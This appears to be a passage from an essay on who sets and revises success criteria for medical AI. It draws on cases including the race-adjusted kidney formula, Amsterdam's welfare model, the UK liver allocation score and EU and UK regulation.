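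*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026) describes a survey of dermatology patients by Haggenmüller and colleagues. The survey used conjoint analysis, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature counted. Explainability accounted for 26.6% and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6%, so these patients put explainability slightly ahead even though they had to make trade-offs.

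But a feature's share in a conjoint survey depends on the range of values the survey offers. If every package is between 90% and 95% accurate, accuracy will hardly affect patients' choices, however much they care about it. The same patients might rank accuracy first if it ranged from 60% to 95%. A standard-setter would therefore be wrong to use the percentages as weights in a rubric.

There is also evidence that people differ. Among the dermatology patients who had used AI before, explainability counted for 29.5% and accuracy for 16.0% on the same questionnaire. The two juries followed the same process but disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose system B, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three systems. COMFORT's patients were in hospital when they answered, while the jurors were members of the public, most of whom had replied to an advertisement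 on a job website. Busch and colleagues used a convenience sample, so their patients don't necessarily represent patients in those 43 countries either.

Patients who work with a research team for longer have also favoured explanations. *Using Arts‐Based Methods to Involve People Living in Tower Hamlets* (2026) mentions a project on severe mental illness in which patient contributors turned the research towards explainable systems. Its source is *Patient and public involvement to build trust in artificial intelligence* (Banerjee, Alsop and colleagues, 2022), which recommends starting with simple models when teaching patient advisers about AI. Patients who have learned how a simple model works may then expect to understand a complex one, so the training itself could affect what they ask for.

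Some of the conflict may disappear once people say what they want explained. Jurors who voted for an unexplained kidney match still thought a doctor should tell the patient and answer her questions. In *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues found that discussion groups in Australia supported AI on certain conditions, but not AI that takes decisions away from health professionals. A criterion that a doctor must be able to discuss a result with the patient could satisfy many jurors and many of COMFORT's patients, although neither group voted on it.

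The method probably explains a good deal of the difference between the juries and COMFORT, but nobody can say how much, because the two studies also involved different people. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning patients at the same hospitals to a simple question about explanations, a forced choice or several days of deliberation. Until then, an organiser who chooses the method also has some influence over the answer.

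### Jurors who wrote their own criteria

The English jurors chose between systems that other people had designed. An Australian jury in 2023 considered a more open question: under what circumstances, if any, should the health system use AI to detect or diagnose disease? *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports that 30 jurors spent 15 days learning online and three days deliberating in Sydney. They wrote 15 recommendations in their own words, each of which needed the support of at least 24 jurors.

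One of the jurors' recommendations is a success criterion in the strict sense. It would require an AI system to perform at least as well as current standard practice to win approval, and regulators to recheck this at regular intervals. As evidence, the jurors wanted independently reviewed research, Australian data unless there was a reason to use foreign data, and tests that reflect real clinical practice. They also wanted ongoing checks that benefits outweigh harms, for health workers as well as patients.

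The jury did not say which outcome to compare or how far a system could fall short and still count as equal. MASAI's researchers had to settle both before recruiting anyone. "Current standard practice" is also ambiguous, as in the dispute over the HIV trials. In a remote town, it could mean the care people receive there or the care they would receive in Sydney. The jurors asked for attention to rural patients, so they might well have chosen the Sydney standard.

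The jurors were unanimous on all but two recommendations. One juror opposed a rule that training data must be diverse, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better. Carter and colleagues point out that this juror shared the others' aim but disagreed about how to achieve it. Requiring broad agreement also favours general statements, and the jurors never had to choose a decision threshold, which would have made the trade-off harder to avoid.

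The organisers invited 6,000 randomly chosen households, and 109 eligible people responded, a low rate of 1.8%. An algorithm then selected jurors who matched the population on several characteristics, but people willing to give up 18 days may be unusually interested in public affairs. About 37% of the jurors had a degree, compared with 26% of Australians.

Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, later used this jury to try out a framework for judging a jury's quality. The framework covers, among other things, whether the question was neutral, whether the jurors resembled the population and whether everyone had a chance to speak. It draws on transcripts, documents and a survey of jurors. The evaluation found several strengths and some things to improve. But most of the evaluators had helped to run the jury, and they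 say that a fuller framework might have revealed more problems.

Smaller studies can reveal criteria that a jury may not think of. *Cautious optimism* (Townsend, Hodge and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 people in Britain, 17 of whom placed themselves in at least one minority or marginalised group. Like other groups, they worried about bias and unexplained decisions, but they also worried that a system would shut out people with a disability, a language barrier or a lack of technical skill. A hospital that tests an automated triage system only on people who can use it will never measure that failure. Twenty interviews can't show how common the worry is, but a single interview that raises it is enough reason to add a test for it.

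It is less clear whether anyone acts on a jury's advice. The University of Wollongong's *AI will transform Australian healthcare. What should we do to get ready?* says the Australian jury's recommendations informed a national policy roadmap, and the English juries' findings informed official British guidance on explaining AI decisions. These claims come from the organisers, and a jury can inform a document without changing any criterion in it. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an editorial on the Australian jury, says the jury's real value will depend on whether the health system carries out its recommendations.

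The lay people with the most power over medical AI research tend to be the least representative. *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (McKay, Williams and colleagues, 2022) explains that juries represent the public well but often have little effect, because they meet once, disband and have no formal link to decision-makers. Standing patient groups follow projects for years and have more influence, but their members are disproportionately white, older, middle-class and well educated. Committees that control access to medical data can refuse a researcher outright, yet many have only one or two lay members. The paper therefore calls for juries, patient groups and committees to share what they learn.

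### Fatigue in arthritis trials

Three cases show what can happen when people affected by a criterion challenge it. Two don't involve AI. One concerns the outcomes measured in drug trials, and the other a simple equation used by laboratories. They are still useful because the disputes were about which outcomes count and which errors are acceptable, and every AI system raises the same questions. Enough time has also passed to see some of the results.

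In the early 1990s, researchers agreed on a core set of outcomes for trials of treatments for rheumatoid arthritis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the joints. The outcomes were tender joints, swollen joints, pain, disability, overall ratings by the patient and the doctor, and a blood test for inflammation, with X-rays in longer trials. Much of the work took place at meetings of OMERACT, an international group that develops outcome measures for rheumatology. Patients filled in some of the ratings but had no say in what was on the list.

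Patients first joined an OMERACT meeting in 2002 and told the researchers that the list left out fatigue. *Patients' perceptions of fatigue in rheumatoid arthritis* (Hewlett et al., 2005) reports interviews with 15 patients, who described an exhaustion unlike ordinary tiredness and felt that doctors ignored it. Researchers then checked whether existing questionnaires could measure fatigue reliably and detect changes in it. In 2006, OMERACT recommended that trials measure fatigue alongside the core set wherever possible, and the main European and American rheumatology societies soon recommended reporting it too.

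Because trials measured fatigue, researchers could later compare how well treatments reduced it. A 2016 Cochrane review combined 32 studies and found that biologic drugs, which block particular parts of the immune response, reduce fatigue by a small to moderate amount. Doctors could not have told patients this if the trials had recorded only the condition of patients' joints and their blood test results.

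Although patients added fatigue as an outcome, it still isn't part of the measure usually used to decide whether a drug works. To count as a responder under this measure, the most common American one, a patient needs at least a 20% improvement in tender joints, in swollen joints and in three of the five other core outcomes, which don't include fatigue. A drug can therefore succeed in its main test while leaving patients as exhausted as before.

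This is the clearest example of patients supplying knowledge that experts lacked. The change was also easy to accept, since measuring one more thing only meant spending a few minutes on another questionnaire.

### Race in the kidney formula

Changing the American kidney formula was harder, because people disagreed about how to distribute errors. Laboratories use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well the kidneys work. A formula that came into wide use after 2009 adjusted the estimate for age and sex, then multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had, on average, more creatinine than other participants with the same kidney function.

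A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, and in the United States a patient who is not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant only when the estimate falls to 20. Suppose two women of the same age have the same creatinine level, and the formula gives each of them 18 before any adjustment for race. The white woman can start building up waiting time, but the adjustment raises the Black woman's estimate to 20.9, which is too high for her to start.

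Medical students and doctors led the campaign against the adjustment, and some hospitals dropped it on their own. In 2020 the country's main kidney charity and its society of kidney specialists set up a task force that included patients and also heard from others. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new formula that did not use race.

*New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared the formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The old formula typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 points in Black patients and 0.5 points in everyone else. The new one typically underestimates it by 3.6 points in Black patients and overestimates it by 3.9 points in everyone else. Judged only by the size of its typical error, the new formula is no better for Black patients and worse for others.

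The case for the change therefore rested on more than accuracy. Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to an individual's body, and that an error that delays a transplant is worse than one of the same size that brings it forward. Underestimating kidney function also does harm, for instance when a doctor prescribes too low a dose because she thinks the patient's kidneys can't clear the drug. Better measurements could reduce the errors, but people still had to decide which errors mattered more.

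In 2022 the national transplant network told hospitals to stop using formulas that include race. From January 2023 hospitals also had to look for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the race adjustment and credit them with the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,300 patients had received an average of two years of credit, according to the Associated Press. One of them, Jazmin Evans, learned that she should have joined the waiting list in 2015 instead of 2019.

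There are far too few donated kidneys, so moving some patients up the list moved others down. The figures measure waiting time and don't show how many deaths the change prevented or caused. They also don't show what patients contributed, because students, doctors and patients were all asking for the same thing, and the task force might have reached its decision without the patients. An AI model trained to minimise its average error can have the same fault as the old formula.

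### Amsterdam's welfare model

The third case does involve AI. Caseworkers in Amsterdam had been choosing which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud, and the city wanted a fairer way to choose. It built a model called Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published an investigation of the model in 2025.

The city took fairness seriously, partly because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud over childcare benefits. Its officials considered several definitions of fairness and looked especially at whether some groups were more likely than others to be investigated without good reason. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers changed how much each training example counted, and the gap shrank.

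The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project. Its members feared discrimination and questioned whether the city should use such a system on welfare applicants at all. The city had asked them how to make the model fair, but no definition of fairness could resolve their objection to using it. The city went ahead with a pilot on real applications in 2023.

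In the pilot, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. The city dropped the project later that year.

Smart Check failed by the city's own criteria, so the council's objection didn't decide the matter. If the pilot had gone well, the city would have had to choose between using a model that met its definition of fairness and listening to the people who had told it not to. The failure also doesn't prove the council right in principle, because its members might have opposed an accurate and unbiased model too. But hearing their objection took the city very little effort, and heeding it would have spared the applicants whom the model wrongly flagged.

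The affected people had the least effect in Amsterdam, where they asked for the most. The council there wanted the city to give up a project in which the city had invested money and reputation. The arthritis patients wanted one more outcome on a list, and researchers could already measure it. The critics of the kidney formula had doctors on their side and an alternative that was nearly as accurate. With only three cases, this pattern may be a coincidence, but it fits McKay and colleagues' observation that advisory bodies depend on others' willingness to listen.

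### A comparison nobody has made

No one in these cases compared how patients fared under criteria set with their help and criteria set without it. Defenders of citizens' juries usually argue instead that a more rigorous process makes the result more legitimate. That may be reason enough to involve people, but a hospital that has to pay for a jury could reasonably ask whether its patients will be better off.

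A trial could test whether involving patients changes the criteria. Researchers would recruit several panels of clinicians and several that also include patients, and give them all the same information about an AI system that flags possible cancers. Each panel would choose the outcomes to measure, the decision threshold and the largest acceptable gap between groups. If the two kinds of panel chose similar criteria, involving patients would have made little difference for that system. If they chose different criteria, researchers could randomly assign hospitals to use one set or the other.

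The hard part would be deciding which hospitals had done better. If the clinicians chose a threshold of 20% and the mixed panels chose 5%, each panel's criteria would tend to favour its own choice. The researchers would have to report every outcome that either kind of panel thought important. They could call one set of criteria better only if the hospitals using it did at least as well on all of those outcomes and better on some.

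They could also ask patients in both groups of hospitals, some months after their tests, which threshold they would have wanted. Patients who have had a false alarm or a late diagnosis know something about it that a panel can only imagine, though they may give too much weight to the harm they experienced.

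## Whether revising criteria makes them weaker

If a hospital asks patients some months after their tests which threshold they would have wanted, their answers may lead it to change its criterion. Defenders of prespecification distrust such changes because people who can rewrite a criterion after seeing the results can make almost any system succeed. Defenders of revision think it is worse to keep a criterion that everyone knows is bad.

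### Choosing the criterion after the results

In the net benefit example with 100 ill people per 1,000, system A ranked first at a threshold of 5% and system B at 20%. If each company may choose the threshold after seeing the results, both can advertise their system as the best on the market.

The more outcomes developers can choose from, the more likely an ineffective AI system is to look better on at least one by chance. Suppose a system makes no difference to patients, and researchers compare it with usual care on 12 unrelated outcomes. With the usual statistical test, the system has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better on any one outcome, so it has a 26% chance (1 − 0.975¹²) of looking significantly better on at least one. With 40 outcomes, the chance is 64%. Outcomes in real trials tend to rise and fall together, which usually lowers these figures, but developers can also choose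 among thresholds, model versions and patient groups, which raises them.

Medical researchers are supposed to prevent this by publishing, before a trial starts, which outcomes they will measure. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading journals enforce this. For all 67 trials that the journals published in six weeks of late 2015, they compared the report with the researchers' original plan, or with the trial's entry in a public register if no plan was available. Whenever the outcomes didn't match, they sent the journal a letter of correction.

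Across the 67 trials, researchers had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes they had promised and 55% of the secondary ones. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, more than five per trial. Fifty-eight of the trials needed a letter.

| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5, all online and some in print |
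| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

The *New England Journal of Medicine* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, though doing so took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. The editors of *Annals* wrote that prespecification "is not an altar at which to worship", because outcomes chosen beforehand can turn out to be poor.

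The *Annals* editors' point was reasonable, but COMPare's rules already allowed for it. CONSORT, the reporting guideline that Goldacre and colleagues applied, lets researchers change their outcomes if they declare the change and explain why. COMPare counted declared changes as correct. Researchers had declared only about 14% of the new outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and said so in their report.

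COMPare didn't examine whether the undeclared changes made treatments look better than they were, but *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* provides some evidence that such changes do. It found that the registered and published primary outcomes differed in 33.4% of trials, and that these trials reported larger effects, even after adjustment for other sources of bias. This correlation can't show that researchers changed outcomes to get those effects. An earlier review of 27 studies, *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials*, found a similar rate of mismatch, with a median of 31%.

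These figures cover medical trials in general, so they are only indirect evidence about AI trials. The MASAI researchers followed good practice by keeping to their primary outcome, even though the rise in cancers found at screening would have made a better headline. Outcome switching would be harder to detect when a hospital compares programs on its own old records, because there may be no published plan to check the result against.

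### When a fixed criterion is wrong

Prespecification makes it harder to cheat, but people can prespecify a bad criterion or stop agreeing with one that seemed good when they chose it. In *Design for value change*, van de Poel (2018) pointed out that people who try to design technology around values had paid little attention to how those values might change once the technology was in use. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, gives the example of social media. As fake news and political polarisation spread on the platforms, truth and the avoidance of harm became new values in decisions about which messages to allow.

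Van de Poel discusses adaptability, flexibility and robustness as features that help a technology cope with such changes. A hospital that can adjust a program's decision threshold in its settings is better off than one that has to buy a new program.

Some criteria need revision even though nobody's values have changed. People may discover that a proxy doesn't track what they care about, or that those who chose the criterion overlooked something patients had cared about all along. Both happened with the score the British health service uses to allocate donated livers.

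### The British liver score

In 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, began offering most livers to patients nationwide instead of by region. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme*, it expected the change to increase the years of life gained from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. When a liver becomes available, a program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each patient. The score is the time the patient would probably live with that liver, minus the time they would probably live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

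Younger patients have more years to gain, but the program counts only the first five, so its score doesn't favour them as one would expect. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, attribute this limit to the developers having only five years of follow-up data.

An invented example shows the effect of this limit. A woman of 30 would live for three years without a transplant and 30 years with one. A man of 65 would live for one year without a transplant and 12 years with one.

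| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years gained over a lifetime | 30 − 3 = 27 | 12 − 1 = 11 |
| Years gained within five years | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |

The woman has far more to gain, but the man gets the liver because all the extra time she would survive without a transplant counts against her, and most of the time she would survive with one isn't counted.

Real patients' scores show the same pattern. In a study published in 2024, researchers applied the score to 1,808 patients from a transplant unit in Edinburgh. The median score was 1,317 days for patients aged 60 and over and 706 days for those aged 25 to 49, although their livers were equally diseased by the standard measures. Within the five-year limit, both groups would survive about equally long with a transplant (1,599 and 1,573 days), so the difference came almost entirely from how long they would survive without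 one (263 and 861 days).

Narayanan and colleagues point out that this means the score hardly measures benefit. If nearly everyone gains about the same number of days from a new liver, the ranking depends on who would die soonest without it. The developers wanted to replace a measure of need with a measure of benefit, but their score still mostly measures need.

### Who objected, and what has changed

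In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told the transplant service that a five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients stood to gain. The group added that long waits also harmed these patients' careers and families, but the service kept the limit.

A different fault led to the first revision. The program predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer without a transplant than otherwise identical patients without cancer, so for about three years it rarely offered them livers. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023), a letter to *The Lancet*, drew attention to the fault and called for more transparency. NHS Blood and Transplant had already updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussion in its monitoring committee, it also stopped counting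 whether a patient was already in hospital.

Neither change removed the five-year limit. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out by accident that the score existed. She learned that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant called similar claims about people under 40 incorrect. It said that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures disprove the claim that young people could never get a liver through the score, but they don't show whether the score undervalues what young people gain.

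The scheme has also had successes. In its first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and patients lived longer after joining the list. Narayanan and colleagues suggest some of the improvement may come from the move to a national system. Death rates on the list also became more equal between age groups, so a revision that shifts livers back to younger patients could cause more older patients to die.

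The transplant service later reviewed the scheme and asked patients for their views. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked the service to reconsider how it weighs age, publish the calculation in a form people can understand, and take account of patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient who waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing."

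The review's draft report largely met these requests. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often begins in early adulthood. In its reply to the draft, *NLOS*, it welcomed recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted factor, base the score on need, include quality of life, and let patients appeal. It also complained that adjustments the service had agreed on more than five years earlier were still not in place. In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that work on implementing it would begin. One of the two people he named to lead that work was Ian Rowe, a co-author of the *Lancet* letter.

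The case is a strong argument against treating a criterion as final. The transplant service looked at who received livers and found that the program was failing cancer patients, so a rule against changing criteria in response to results would have prolonged the harm.

But the proposed changes differ in kind. Counting more than five years of survival would bring the score closer to its designers' original aim of maximising the years of life gained. Adding quality of life would change that aim. If more livers go to people who feel terrible but would survive for years without a transplant, deaths on the waiting list may rise. Someone who looked only at deaths would then call the new scheme a failure, but a patient whose itching had kept her awake for two years might call it a success.

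### The FDA's plan for changing software

Regulators of medical AI have had to deal with revision because developers keep updating their models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can later make the changes described in it without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

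The Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, lists the plan's three parts. First, the company describes the changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them. Mondaq, a legal news service, explains that the protocol has to cover data handling, retraining, performance tests and the update procedure for each change. Third, the company assesses the benefits and risks of the changes.

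Suppose a company expects to retrain its mammography program as clinics buy new X-ray machines. Its plan might require the new version to find at least 85% of the cancers in a fixed set of images and raise no more false alarms than the old one. If the new version passes, the company can release it. If it finds only 83%, the company can't decide afterwards that 83% is good enough and still rely on the plan.

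This is prespecification for a system that changes. The company may improve the model many times, but it has stated in advance what counts as an acceptable version. Bielick and colleagues instead want communities to have authority over the evaluation criteria. A community board might conclude that 85% was the wrong target, or that the company should have measured interval cancers. The choice between those measures can determine whether an update looks like progress, as it did with the newer version of MASAI's program. A change control plan doesn't help the board make that choice.

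But the two ideas are compatible, because a standard-setter could write a similar plan for the criteria themselves. The plan would state beforehand what evidence would reopen the criteria, when regular reviews will take place, and how changes will apply to systems already in use. For the liver score, such a plan might have required a review as soon as ten years of survival data were available.

### How to revise a standard without weakening it

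A revision weakens a standard if it lets through systems that the old version rightly rejected. Several rules make this less likely, or at least easier to notice.

The most important rule is that new criteria apply only to future tests. A company whose program failed on interval cancers may persuade everyone that another outcome matters more, but the failed test remains a failure, and the company has to run a new test on that outcome. This rule concerns claims of success and shouldn't delay help for patients. If a hospital learns that its program misses cancers in one group, it should act at once. Likewise, the American transplant network was right to credit Black patients for the waiting time they had lost under the old kidney formula.

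Standard-setters also need to publish their reasons for each revision, so that outsiders can tell whether they were responding to new findings about patients or favouring a company. They should keep every version of the criteria, so that if an old brochure says a program passed, a hospital can look up which criteria it met.

The remaining rule is to report both old and new scores. In this invented example, a standard-setter revises the criteria for a health chatbot between annual tests.

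| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's system | 72 | 83 |
| This year's system | 74 | 85 |

A company whose published score rose from 72 last year to 85 this year can announce a gain of 13 points. But last year's system would have scored 83 under the new criteria, so 11 of those points come from the change in criteria. The new system is only 2 points better than the old one under either set of criteria.

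If the pass mark stays at 80, the revised criteria move last year's system from a clear fail to a pass. The revision may still be right, for instance if the old criteria penalized advice that doctors now know to be good. But the standard-setter has to defend that reason, and the higher score isn't evidence for it.

The measured improvement can also depend on which criteria are used. If this year's system scored 89 under the new criteria, it would be 2 points better than last year's by the old criteria and 6 points better by the new ones. The extra 4 points might come from real progress on something the old criteria ignored, such as explaining risks clearly, or from the developer seeing the new criteria and training the system to satisfy them. The standard-setter can't tell which from the scores alone, so it should publish all four scores and test the system on questions the developer hasn't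 seen.

Researchers can report both scores only if they still have the old answers or systems to grade again. This is easy with chatbots if researchers save the replies, and Hisada and colleagues graded the same replies under translated and adapted criteria. It may be impossible with clinical trials. For example, researchers who never asked arthritis patients about fatigue can't score a finished trial on it. But in later trials they can measure the old outcomes alongside the new one, as the rheumatologists did, so that the results remain comparable with earlier trials.

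These rules work better against hidden weakening than open weakening. A standard-setter under pressure from industry could publish its reasons, keep every version, report both scores and still weaken the criteria each year. Critics could prove it, but stopping it would take someone with the power to refuse the revision.

### How thermometers improved

Scientists have often had to revise a standard without having a better one to check it against. Hasok Chang (not Ruth Chang, who proposed parity) studied how they did this for temperature in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). The makers of the first thermometers had no trusted thermometer to test them against, so they built instruments that mostly agreed with the feeling of hot and cold. Once the instruments had proved consistent, people used them to correct the feeling. For example, lukewarm water feels warm to a hand that has been in ice, and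 we now say that this feeling is mistaken.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. As The HPS Podcast summarises it, people begin inquiry from an imperfect position and use what they learn to correct that position. Each stage depends on the one before it, so people who threw out the old standard entirely would have nothing to build the next one on.

One of Chang's cases shows how uncertain the middle of the process can be. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns, which were far too hot for a mercury thermometer, with pieces of clay that shrank as they got hotter. He linked his scale to the ordinary one by measuring how much a piece of silver expanded. Other people had trouble reproducing his clay pieces, and critics doubted his conversion. But lecture notes from NYU quote Chang as saying that each of the critics' standards was "as poorly established as Wedgwood's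 own". The main advantage of the critics' standards was that they agreed with each other.

Agreement between independent methods can support a criterion for AI. If a benchmark, a hospital trial and patients' reports all rank two chatbots in the same order, each gives some reason to trust the others. If only the benchmark disagrees, that is a reason to revise it, even though nobody has a perfect measure of a good chatbot.

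Temperature may be too favourable a comparison. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) applies Chang's ideas to questionnaires about quality of life and finds that people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not that of quality of life. For one patient on the liver waiting list, quality of life may mean being able to work, and for another, sleeping through the night. Different thermometers came to agree because they were measuring the same thing, but questionnaires written by people with different ideas of a good life may never agree, however often researchers revise them.

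Successive correction should therefore work well for the part of the liver score that predicts how long people live, because longer records will improve the predictions and doctors can check them against what happens. It will work less well for deciding how much weight to give two years of itching against a small risk of death. Patients can explain what the itching is like, and a committee can correct a weight that it set in ignorance, but no later measurement will show which weight was right.

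### A record of past revisions

Defenders of prespecification expect that people allowed to revise a criterion will usually loosen it, while defenders of revision expect that they will mostly fix its flaws. A few famous cases can't settle which is more common, because people remember scandals and successes and forget routine changes.

Researchers could collect every revision of a large group of standards, such as the criteria that regulators, hospitals and benchmark developers have used for medical AI over ten years. For each revision, they would record the date, the stated reasons, who asked for it, and whether those people had already seen test results. They would then grade the same systems under the old and new versions and track patients' outcomes.

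If revision tends to weaken standards, we would expect most changes to raise the scores of systems already on sale. Changes should often come soon after a disappointing result, at the request of those responsible for it. Harms that both sides recognise, such as missed cancers, should become more common afterwards. If revision mostly repairs standards, we would expect scores to fall about as often as they rise, and the new criteria to predict patients' later health better than the old ones did.

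The comparison would be more useful if it separated revisions that followed the rules from those that didn't. Perhaps announced changes do little damage and unannounced ones do a lot. If so, the two sides would have less to argue about. Even then, nobody could use the record to judge revisions like the one that adds quality of life to the liver score until people agreed on which later outcomes count as harm.

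Researchers would also have to include proposals that standard-setters rejected, or they would count the harm from bad revisions but not the harm from rejecting good ones. Such a record would include the patient group's 2015 warning, with an estimate of how many years of life younger patients lost and older patients gained because the five-year limit stayed in place.

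## Who has the authority to set and change the criteria

The patient group that warned about the British liver score in 2015 could only advise, because NHS Blood and Transplant had the authority to decide. Many organisations now give advice on the criteria for medical AI, but few can make anyone follow it.

### The candidates

The table compares seven kinds of organisation that might set the criteria. An organisation is captured when it favours a group it should be judging, or one that pays it, over the people it should serve.

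| | What it knows best | Whom it answers to | How others could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | How the system works and where it failed in testing | Owners and customers | Their income already depends on passing |
| Clinicians' bodies | How a tool fits into care | Their members | Payments from companies, or threats to members' own work |
| Regulators | Evidence and reports of harm from many products | Ministers, legislatures and courts | Dependence on industry for data and staff, political pressure to attract investment |
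| Agencies that assess value for money | What else the money could buy | Health ministers | Governments that want to spend less, companies that want higher prices |
| Standards organisations | How to write requirements that engineers can test | Their national members | Companies that can afford to send more experts |
| Public health bodies | Effects on whole populations | Governments | Pressure to meet targets or save money |
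| Patient groups | What illness and treatment are like | Members and donors | Funding from companies |

Developers have the most obvious conflict of interest. *Trustworthy AI in Health* (Colbert, Druga and colleagues) examines Vara AI, a program that German clinics use to read mammograms. Its certification rested largely on an observational study that the developer co-funded and co-wrote, and that the researchers registered eight months after it began. Outside the study, the company tests its own model without an independent audit trail. The program may still be as good as the study suggests. OpenAI has a similar conflict because it recruited the physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria and tests its own models against them.

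Clinicians can also have an interest in the result. Norris and colleagues (2012) compared 12 guidelines on whether women in their forties should have routine mammograms. Five of the eight guidelines that recommended routine screening had a radiologist among their authors, and none of the other four did. Radiologists may favour screening because it gives them work, or because they see the cancers it finds. Twelve guidelines are too few to show whether having a radiologist as an author affects the recommendation, but a health service that chooses who writes a guideline may be influencing its conclusion.

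### Europe: from the law to the manufacturer

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an outside assessment. The Act requires these devices to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an "acceptable" level of remaining risk, but it sets no limit on how many cancers a device may miss.

The EU AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request. If a company follows such a standard, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may choose another method, but must then prove that it is good enough. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that the real rule-making would therefore take place in standards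 committees.

Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, jointly run the main committee, JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts and cast the votes. European consumer groups and trade unions can take part and comment but can't vote. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 143 members and reported that just over half came from companies or consultancies and about 9% from civil society. These figures don't show that anyone weakened a standard, and companies know a lot about testing. But a small patient charity can rarely spare someone for years of meetings, so it may miss committee decisions that matter to the charity's members.

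Even the finished AI standards may not contain a threshold. ISO 14971, the standard that device makers use to manage risk, doesn't set acceptable levels of risk. Each manufacturer has to set its own, and an outside assessor checks its reasoning. If the AI standards work the same way, much of the authority that the European Parliament passed to a committee will end up with the developer.

The standards are also late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, whether or not the standards are ready. A device on the market by then will come under those rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though it must still comply with the EU's older medical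 device law.

The delay was one of the industry body's key recommendations, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*. But companies did not get everything. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move medical devices to a part of the Act where device law would take over most of its requirements, as IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes, but the final agreement left devices under the Act itself. The Commission did gain the power to limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

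*Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, from Team-NB, the association that represents the outside assessors, warns that they may need a new authorisation under the AI Act and might not be able to apply for it until early 2027. Patients do not make decisions at any point in this chain, but they can advise through their governments or the organisations that take part in standards work.

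### Britain: wide consultation and a committee of experts

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), set up a commission in September 2025 to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* names 12 core members, mostly doctors, academics and heads of health organisations. None represents a patient organisation, though the deputy chair is England's Patient Safety Commissioner. The MHRA's *Regulation of AI in healthcare* nevertheless describes the commission as bringing together experts from patient groups and the public, among others.

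Four working groups supported the commission. According to lists the MHRA published in March 2026, the technology group has 31 organisations, including Google, Microsoft AI, Anthropic and Palantir. Nearly all of the 31 are companies, trade associations, or firms that advise or invest in companies. The health systems group also has 31 organisations. One of these, National Voices, is a coalition of health and care charities, and the others include hospitals, professional bodies, universities and companies that certify devices.

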